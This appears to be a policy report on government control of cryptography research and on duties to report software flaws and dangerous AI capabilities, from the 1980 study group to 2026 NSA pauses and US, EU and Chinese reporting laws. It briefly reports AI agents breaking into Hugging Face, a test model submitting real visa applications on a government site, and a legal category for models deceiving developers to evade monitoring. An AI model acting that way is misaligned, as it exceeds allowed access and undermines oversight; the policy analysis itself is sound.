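The Davida case led the American Council on Education, which represents universities, to set up a Public Cryptography Study Group. The group first met in March 1980. Its members came mostly from scientific and academic societies and included Davida and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. The chairman, Werner Baum, had been chancellor of Davida's university when the secrecy order arrived.

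Schwartz could not show the group why public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security, so he suggested that they provisionally accept that it could. In May the members voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint on publication and to decide later whether they wanted one.

A draft from that autumn proposed that authors and journals voluntarily send the agency any article containing a narrowly defined kind of cryptographic information. If the agency's staff objected and could not resolve the matter with the author, a committee of five people with security clearances would read the article. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from outside the government. The committee would advise the director on whether the government should try to stop publication. Each stage of the procedure would have a strict time limit.

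Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who helped edit the journal *Cryptologia*, complained that few members of the study group knew any cryptology and that some had worked as consultants for the agency. The House Committee on Government Operations objected that, as of mid-September 1980, the public members had not received the Justice Department's opinion on prior restraint, which the government's side had held for more than two years.

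The group recommended a fully voluntary version of the plan in February 1981, with Davida dissenting. Authors could legally ignore it, and those who submitted papers could still publish them over the agency's objections. Even a complete count of the papers the agency reviewed would be a poor measure of the plan's success, because the researchers who distrusted the agency most could choose not to submit their work.

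A paper could still become public after its owner agreed to the NSA's request not to publish it. In 1989 Xerox let the agency see a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a good deal of business with the government, agreed. A reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

### What happened in 2026

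On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) saying that each had independently discovered flaws in some internet encryption while testing its own unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics underlying the encryption, so they were not new. The companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

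They also wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. They had limited who could see the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The statement did not mention a pause in research.

Most other details come from unnamed sources. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article, VandeHei (2026) traces the affair to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration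 asked them to pause this work, but VandeHei was not sure that all of them had.

A Reuters story from that day, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request and that the agency had sent them proposed rules. The rules would require people in the AI industry to have government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and companies to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in codes. The agency was also considering whether to require a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

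*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that other outlets had already published parts of the story. The NSA replied to the reports on December 8, according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | The government and the AI companies begin private talks about encryption | VandeHei, naming no sources |
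| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography work on hold | One unnamed person, in Geo News |
| November | Google's cryptography research nearly stops | Unnamed people, in Geo News |
| November 30 | The Information reports a recent pause at OpenAI | Geo News |
| December 2 | The NSA publicly urges a faster move to post-quantum codes | The agency, on the record |
| December 3 | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | Geo News |
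| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found and reported weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI, on the record |
| December 6 | Reuters reports the proposed rules | Two unnamed people, in Geo News |
| December 8 | The NSA says that it is not slowing technology down | The agency, in The Straits Times |

The pauses probably happened. Reuters had approximate dates for two of them, and none of the companies denied the story when asked. OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, and Anthropic and Google did not respond. But the news outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

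The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies protect themselves from foreign spies. But DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Officials could have asked for a pause in one small field and still believed they were not holding back technology in general.

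The scope of the pauses is also unclear. On November 30, when Anthropic had supposedly been on hold for at least a month, it published new results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum codes. Anthropic and outside experts both say these results are separate from the weaknesses the company reported privately. Anthropic may have finished the lattice work before October, or the request may have covered only attacks on codes already in wide use.

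### No law named

None of these accounts identifies a legal power the government used to obtain the pauses. Reuters could not determine whether the proposed rules would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them.

Existing laws fit this case badly. A company has no obvious reason to seek a patent on a flaw in someone else's code, so the Invention Secrecy Act would not apply, and the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information. Publishing classified information about codes is a crime, but the president's classification order generally does not let officials classify a company's independent findings.

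Export controls are the closest fit. The government used them against encryption software in the 1990s but relaxed them after a judge ruled against the licensing system in Bernstein's case. The Justice Department's 1978 advice would also weigh against using export rules to stop private researchers from publishing mathematics.

The government may not need a law if the companies cooperate. Four centrifuge companies stopped their research in the 1960s when the Atomic Energy Commission, on which they depended, asked them to. AI companies also have reasons to stay on good terms with officials, including the federal government's review of models before release. The law doesn't require a company to comply with such a request, but refusing might hurt the company.

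The proposed first look at findings would require the company to report them to the government but leave it free to publish, unless officials also imposed a duty of silence. The proposed clearance requirement would determine who could do the research. Neither of the two older statutes does that on its face, since both mainly govern what people disclose. Reuters noted that the government often requires clearances for private employees on sensitive government work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

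### The dispute over the pause

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a December 6 podcast. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and thought officials were right to decide how companies conducted it and "who sees what when". He described encryption as a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. His support is somewhat persuasive because his own company's research was reportedly among the work on hold, but he had good reason not to quarrel with the agency in public.

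The main argument for control is that someone might steal the findings. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The NSA said on December 8 that foreign spies were "actively targeting" the companies' technology and people. An unfinished attack on a widely used code would be worth stealing. Organizations need years to replace their encryption, so secrecy could be useful even if it lasted only until they had done so.

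Inman worried mostly that foreign governments would improve their own codes after reading American research, whereas officials in 2026 feared that a foreign government would break the codes Americans use. The newer fear is a stronger reason to keep the details of an attack secret for a time, but a weaker reason to stop research, because Americans also need to know which of their codes are unsafe.

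Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the agency's effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right about the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others with similar models could make them too. But a government does not need a permanent monopoly if it only wants time to replace its codes.

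How much time it would gain depends on how far behind its rivals are. One of Reuters's sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause had used up about two-thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough, because the lead in cryptography may differ from the general lead in AI, and Chinese laboratories may not be working on the same problems.

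In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, accepts part of the government's case. She welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should take care in disclosing attacks on codes in use. But she argues against slowing the research itself, because people trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

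The lattice papers support her argument. They describe a new quantum attack on some of the codes that might replace today's, and outside experts could examine it as soon as it appeared. Goldwasser concluded that the attack would need computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. Without such work, organizations would be adopting the new codes with less evidence that they were safe.

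Castro (2026) makes a similar case in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Castro argues that American consumers, businesses and government offices will be more exposed to attack if fewer researchers look for weaknesses. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that large companies and independent experts raised the same objection.

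Castro also gives reasons to distrust the NSA in particular. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken encryption, including by influencing a federal standard for generating keys. The standards agency later withdrew that method.

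The NSA protects American communications but also reads foreign ones, and an unrepaired weakness can help it read them. Under the proposed first look, an agency that always heard about a flaw first could delay a warning while it exploited the flaw. On the evidence so far, the NSA did not do this for long in 2026. It told organizations to move to safer codes, and according to VandeHei it issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected.

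Still, if the talks began in the summer, defenders outside the small group that knew waited more than two months for that warning. They acted quickly once they had it. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. A hospital or a bank could have started planning in September if someone had told it. But an earlier warning might have sent attackers looking for the flaw before anyone was ready to replace the vulnerable encryption.

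The proposed clearances would affect foreign staff most. AI companies employ experts from many countries, and Reuters noted that the companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict important research to Americans. One of its sources said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Such researchers could move to a laboratory abroad, where the agency would have no control over their work.

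### What voluntary reporting achieved

In 2026 the government learned of a serious private discovery, although no one had a known legal duty to report it. Two companies say they came forward quickly, and a third reportedly told officials something as well. That is a better result than the NSA had in the 1970s, when it learned about academic work from grant proposals, patent applications and journals.

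The circumstances in 2026 were unusually favorable to an informal arrangement. Only a few companies had models that could do this work, and they already dealt regularly with federal officials. The danger was obvious to anyone who used the internet, including the companies. Hundreds of professors with no such contacts, each holding a result of uncertain importance, would be much harder to bring into such an arrangement. The public record also doesn't show whether another company found something similar and told nobody.

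How officials respond to one report may affect whether they receive others. Davida sent his invention to the Patent Office and got a secrecy order. If the accounts of the pauses are right, the AI companies reported their progress and then had to stop work, while a competitor that said nothing could have continued. A company that expects to be stopped may test its models less thoroughly, or finish its work before telling anyone. Nobody has shown that companies have done this, and the reported pauses are too recent for much evidence either way.

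An informal arrangement also leaves a company with little protection if it disagrees with the government. The 1980 draft had time limits and a committee with a majority from outside the government. Inman had wanted the government to go to court before it restricted anyone's work, and to pay for any losses the restriction caused. The press accounts of the 2026 pauses and proposed rules describe no deadline, outside review or compensation.

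## Present duties to report software flaws and AI risks

The AI companies that told the US government in 2026 about weaknesses in encryption had no known legal duty to do so. China and the European Union do require companies to report flaws in their own software, and California, New York and the EU have passed laws on reporting dangers from AI. China's rules date from 2021, but none of the other duties applied before August 2025, so their wording is more informative than their short record of use.

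### Software flaws in China

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read someone else's files. Security specialists call it a zero-day if the program's maker does not know about it, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Makers want to learn about vulnerabilities to fix them. Intelligence agencies also want to learn about them, sometimes to break into other people's computers.

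Since September 1, 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that supply hardware or software to ensure that any flaws they discover or hear of in their products are repaired, and to help users protect themselves (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the supplier must also report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report names the product and the affected versions, and describes the flaw's technical features and likely effects. The duty applies even if nobody has used the flaw in an attack, so the ministry can learn of a way into a product before a repair exists.

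The ministry's reporting platform passes the information to China's national computer emergency team and to a center under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The Ministry of Public Security also helped write the rules. It shares supervision with the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, according to a 2021 analysis by the lawyers Duan and Xie.

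Lawyers disagree about who must report. The article that sets the two-day deadline names product suppliers, and a separate article requires network operators only to check and repair flaws. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, instead applies the deadline to network operators, a much larger group that includes most organizations with a computer network.

China's rules require suppliers to report flaws but only encourage independent researchers to report them to suppliers. Researchers must consult the supplier and the authorities before publishing a flaw that has no repair yet, and may not give details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the supplier. The Chinese text of another article of the rules bans "illegally" collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws, which leaves room for ordinary research but does not specify how much. The Record summarizes this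 article as a complete ban.

Under the Cybersecurity Law as it stood in 2021, a supplier that ignored a warning or caused harm by not complying could be fined only 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $8,000 to $77,000 at the time.

In the best-known use of official pressure, the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months but did not fine it. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that a vast number of programs use to record events, and reported the flaw to the volunteers who maintain the tool. The ministry said it heard about the flaw from someone else on December 9. Alibaba did not supply Log4j, so the two-day duty did not clearly apply. The suspension suggests that a company that depends on the ministry's goodwill should report more than the rules require.

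### Whether reported flaws reach state hackers

B2B Cyber Security, a trade publication, describes a report on the rules by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The think tank's analysts suspected that the ministry's database was contributing to Chinese state hackers' steady supply of zero-days. They found that the ministry had arrangements to share data with organizations that included a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's foreign hacking. If the analysts were right about those arrangements, the hackers had access to the reports in the database, though this does not establish that the hackers used them.

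In November 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese hackers had used more zero-days over the previous year, which it thought probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rules. The increase could also have come from Chinese groups getting better at finding flaws themselves, or from security companies getting better at noticing attacks. China had also discouraged its researchers from entering foreign hacking contests since 2018, which probably kept more of their discoveries in the country before the reporting duty existed.

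An older study comes closer to showing how an agency treats the flaws it receives. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates in the American national database of flaws with those in a Chinese one run by the Ministry of State Security. The Chinese database was usually faster but was slow to publish some of the flaws most useful to hackers. After Recorded Future reported this, the database's operators changed many of the original publication dates. The delays suggest that someone was checking flaws for their value in attacks before warning the public, and the altered dates make an innocent explanation harder to believe. However, the study looked at a different database and was done four years before suppliers had to report flaws.

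None of this evidence traces a single flaw from a supplier's mandatory report to an attack. There is strong evidence that the ministry's reports can reach state hackers. It is plausible that hackers have used them, but the evidence for that is circumstantial. A better test would be to examine attacks that began after a supplier reported a flaw but before it released a fix. Outsiders cannot do this because the ministry does not publish the dates of the reports.

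### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and also cover products already on sale.

A manufacturer must report a flaw only when it learns that someone is actively exploiting it. The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an intruder planting malicious code in the product's updates.

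An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a repair or other protective measure becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification.

Each report goes through a single online platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team must normally forward the report to its counterparts in every member state where the product is sold. It may delay forwarding on cybersecurity grounds, and in the most sensitive cases ENISA at first receives only an outline. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, so the Act does not require secrecy. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

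In October 2023 dozens of security researchers signed an open letter warning that these reports would give governments a store of unrepaired flaws, which spies could use and criminals could steal. They asked lawmakers to forbid agencies from using the reports for intelligence or attack. Lawmakers added the powers to delay sharing instead of expressly banning these uses.

The EU rule still gives an intelligence agency less useful information than the Chinese one does. By the time a European report arrives, at least one attacker already knows about the flaw, and the maker is usually hurrying to fix it. The disadvantage is that officials don't learn about dangerous flaws that makers have found but attackers have not. By early December 2026, makers had been filing reports for less than three months, which is too short a time to judge how well the system works.

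### Flaws that US agencies keep

The United States has no general law that requires a software company to tell the government about a flaw nobody has exploited. It does have a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for flaws that federal agencies find or obtain. The White House published the current version in November 2017.

An agency that learns of a new software flaw not yet publicly known must submit it to a secretariat at the NSA. The secretariat tells the other participating agencies within one business day, and they then have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. If the agencies cannot agree whether to tell the product's maker, a board of agency representatives decides. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw would be for spying or police work. If the government keeps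 the flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

The yearly review seems to have some effect. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret. But it did not publish how many it was still keeping secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it discloses. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure does not show how serious the other 9 percent were, or how long the agency had used the disclosed flaws before it reported them.

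The procedure also has exceptions. An agreement with a private seller or a foreign partner can prevent the government from disclosing a flaw. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. The FBI then said it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review.

The clearest evidence that a government can lose control of a flaw it keeps secret also comes from the United States. The NSA had exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before someone stole the tool it used. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations that had not installed the patch. The NSA had found this flaw itself,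 but a flaw reported to it by a company would be just as easy to steal.

A newer federal clearinghouse may collect far more flaws. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 and the Federal Register published, directed the Treasury to set it up with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks them and helps to distribute repairs. Participation is voluntary. The order does not mention the equities process or limit what the NSA may do with a flaw it learns about this way, so a company would need to settle how its reports may be used before handing anything over.

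### Reports of AI incidents

AI laws can require a developer to report an incident, a risk it has assessed, or a capability it has found. Legislators have done the most on incident reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

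- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
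- the model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The report must reach the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but must consider trade secrets and security when doing so. The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary.

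Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains such a model has the same duty to report incidents but faces no fine under the law for ignoring it. The law does not forbid developers from discussing incidents publicly.

Two events in 2026 show how much these definitions leave out. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the state laws did not cover what had happened. The first three categories require physical injury or harm on an enormous scale. The fourth might apply if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, but only if the company also concluded that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could easily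 decide that it did not.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the other event, in which a model that Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. SB 53 probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and going to the wrong website is not obviously deception.

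The White House responded in October by demanding that developers disclose such incidents immediately. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, though it put an official in charge of building a reporting system. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that at the end of November companies still decided how, when and what to report.

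New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or having good reason to believe so, a much shorter deadline than California's. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

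The EU AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a single death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

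The Act does not give a number of days, but the Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets one for companies that sign it.

| What happened | First report due after the provider learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
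| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act but can show its compliance in another way. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports, but the provider remains free to disclose it.

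Neither system has much of a record yet. California's first yearly summary is due in 2027. It will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers may not be able to tell whether a low number reflects few incidents or a narrow definition. The European definition would probably cover more of 2026's events, but it too might exclude an agent that breaks into a company's computers without doing serious damage.

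### Reports of model risks

A risk report can reach the government before anyone is harmed. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. They are confidential in the same way as incident reports, and the same $1 million penalty applies.

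This part of SB 53 is the closest any American law comes to confidential disclosure of dangers inside an AI company. Developers often use a model for months before customers see it, for example to write code or do research. But the office receives only a summary, and the developer decides what to assess and how much detail to give. The law does not provide for inspectors or for officials to test the model.

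The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what belongs in a summary. It includes a model that gives someone expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition is narrower for cyberattacks, where it refers to a model that carries out an attack "with no meaningful human oversight". So a model that helps someone break into a power company is much harder to fit into the definition than one that helps someone make a virus.

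SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain in general terms what they removed and keep the full framework for five years, but they do not have to send the removed passages to the state.

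European officials receive more under the code of practice. A company that signs it gives the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories must always examine four risks: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Help with hacking therefore counts even when a person is directing the model.

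The main limit in Europe is timing, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will, which can happen during training. But that notice concerns the amount of computing, and a model can become dangerous long after its developer has filed the notice. If the company keeps the model for its own research, it may never have to file the full report.

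### Reports of capabilities

The United States briefly had a rule aimed directly at capabilities. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some power over industry, to require reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who owned the model weights and how the companies were protecting those weights.

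They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the order listed several subjects the results had to cover, including biological weapons and a model's ability to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. They had to report these results even if no incident had occurred and they did not plan to release the model.

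In January 2024 the White House said it was already using these powers to obtain reports. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Officials had used the system for about a year and published nothing that would let outsiders judge what they had learned from it.

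### Washington's unpublished review

Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, asks companies for access to their models instead of a written report. It directs officials to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, subject to agreed protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Under the order, these provisions do not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

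Officials finished the detailed framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from unnamed people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers closed models (those that developers do not let others download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, only some employees may use the model, and the developer must keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

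Companies may have trouble finding out what they agreed to. Axios reported in September that officials at the August meeting did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so participants were relying largely on memory. One person summed up the definition of a covered model as officials telling the industry "you know what I mean". Semafor found that uninvited companies might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. The secrecy also goes beyond what the order requires. Fortune (2026) noted that the order allows the government to classify how it designates models, but the framework's thresholds and list of trusted partners are also unpublished.

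Officials have some security reasons for secrecy. A published hacking benchmark would show rivals what the NSA considers dangerous, much as a public list of sensitive patent fields would have in 1948. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the benchmark. Neither reason explains why officials would hide the deadlines, the companies' rights or the way to contest a decision.

Critics doubt that the review is voluntary. Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October. He argues this at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works.

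Conner's main evidence is a sequence of events in the summer of 2026. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wider launch. Conner concludes that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and interpreted the request with that in mind.

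That conclusion is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but a reasonable one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that seldom agrees with Conner's, used almost the same phrase to Semafor: a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Later, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a leader of the task force, openly threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not work with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

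The counterargument relies on the order itself. An article in Lawfare described the order's section on reviewing models as "conspicuously hands-off". The administration was also particularly concerned about Mythos because Anthropic had announced the model's advanced hacking abilities in April, and Conner accepts that the export controls may have been legitimate. A government can restrict one dangerous product without licensing a whole industry. The counterargument weakened in December, when VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

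VandeHei did not name the models, their developers or his sources. "Rejected" could mean that officials blocked a release, or only that they asked for more safeguards and the company agreed. If the report is right, companies are treating the government's answer as binding, whatever the order calls it. Heath (2026) had warned in June, in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, that the order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A mandatory system would need statutory authority, and the order invokes no statute for that purpose.

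A company under review has fewer formal protections than an inventor under a patent secrecy order, who can petition and claim compensation. The June order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, and nobody publishes a count of models reviewed, delayed or rejected. But the planned review lasts at most 30 days, far shorter than most secrecy orders.

The review also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and it depends on developers who want to stay on good terms with Washington. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that many of the best open models are Chinese. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

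In September, six companies made further voluntary pledges to the White House in an accord that Trump called "morally binding". They have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

### A capability that no one has to report

Suppose an American company trains a model and lets only its own researchers use it. One of them discovers that the model, guided by a skilled person, can find serious weaknesses in encryption that banks and hospitals use. The model follows its instructions, nobody has attacked anything, and the company has no plan to release the model.

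| Law or process | Why it would not require a report |
|---|---|
| China's rules on software flaws | The company does not supply the flawed product |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The company is not the manufacturer, and nobody has exploited the flaw |
| US equities process | It binds federal agencies, not private companies |
| California's incident reports | There has been no injury, catastrophic harm or deception by the model |
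| California's risk summaries | A person is directing the model, so it does not fit the law's definition of a cyberattack risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | It is not yet in force, and there has been no incident |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The model is not on the EU market |
| Federal pre-release review | It is voluntary, and the company is not preparing a release |

The entry for California's risk summaries is the least certain. A model that can find such weaknesses with a person's help might soon be able to attack systems alone, so a cautious company would mention it, but a company that preferred not to would have a good legal argument. If the model could instead help someone make a biological weapon, a large developer that had assessed the danger would have to include it in its next summary, which could be up to three months away.

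This example resembles the encryption findings of 2026. The revoked 2023 order would probably have covered such a model if its training had used enough computing power and the company had tested it for hacking ability.

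## Designing a duty to report dangerous AI capabilities

To cover the company in that example, a law would have to require a report before any release, attack or injury. People have been drafting such rules since at least 2024, and most drafts draw more on the way security researchers handle software flaws than on patent secrecy or nuclear classification.

### The coordinated disclosure proposal

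A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes the details once a fix exists. A proposal from June 2024, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, would apply a similar process, called coordinated disclosure, to "dual-use" AI capabilities, meaning those that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. Defenders could also use some of these capabilities.

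AI companies, the evaluators they hire, independent researchers and government testers would all report dangerous capabilities to a single federal office. Congress would make reporting compulsory for developers of the most advanced models. The office would judge how serious each report was and pass it to a working group for the kind of danger involved. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would lead the group on hacking, and the Department of Health and Human Services the group on biological weapons. The groups could also warn private companies, such as firms that make DNA to order, which could then improve how they screen orders.

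The proposal illustrates this with a model that becomes good at attacking critical infrastructure partway through training. The developer reports it, CISA confirms the result, and agencies use the model to find and fix weaknesses. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves little with it. The scenario is plausible, but defenders have a year in it, and by some estimates that circulated in 2026 they might have about three months.

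A report would include test results, planned safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training techniques, so someone who stole the report would learn what the model could do but not how to build it. The proposal estimated that 15 staff could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million.

The paper assumes that good tests exist or soon will, and it does not settle which results are serious enough to report. It notes that one official might use "high" for a danger expected to kill ten people and another for one expected to kill 1,000. It suggests four possible locations for the office, in three departments, without choosing one. It leaves to later research both other countries and capabilities that appear only when someone connects a finished model to new tools.

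### Bills in Congress

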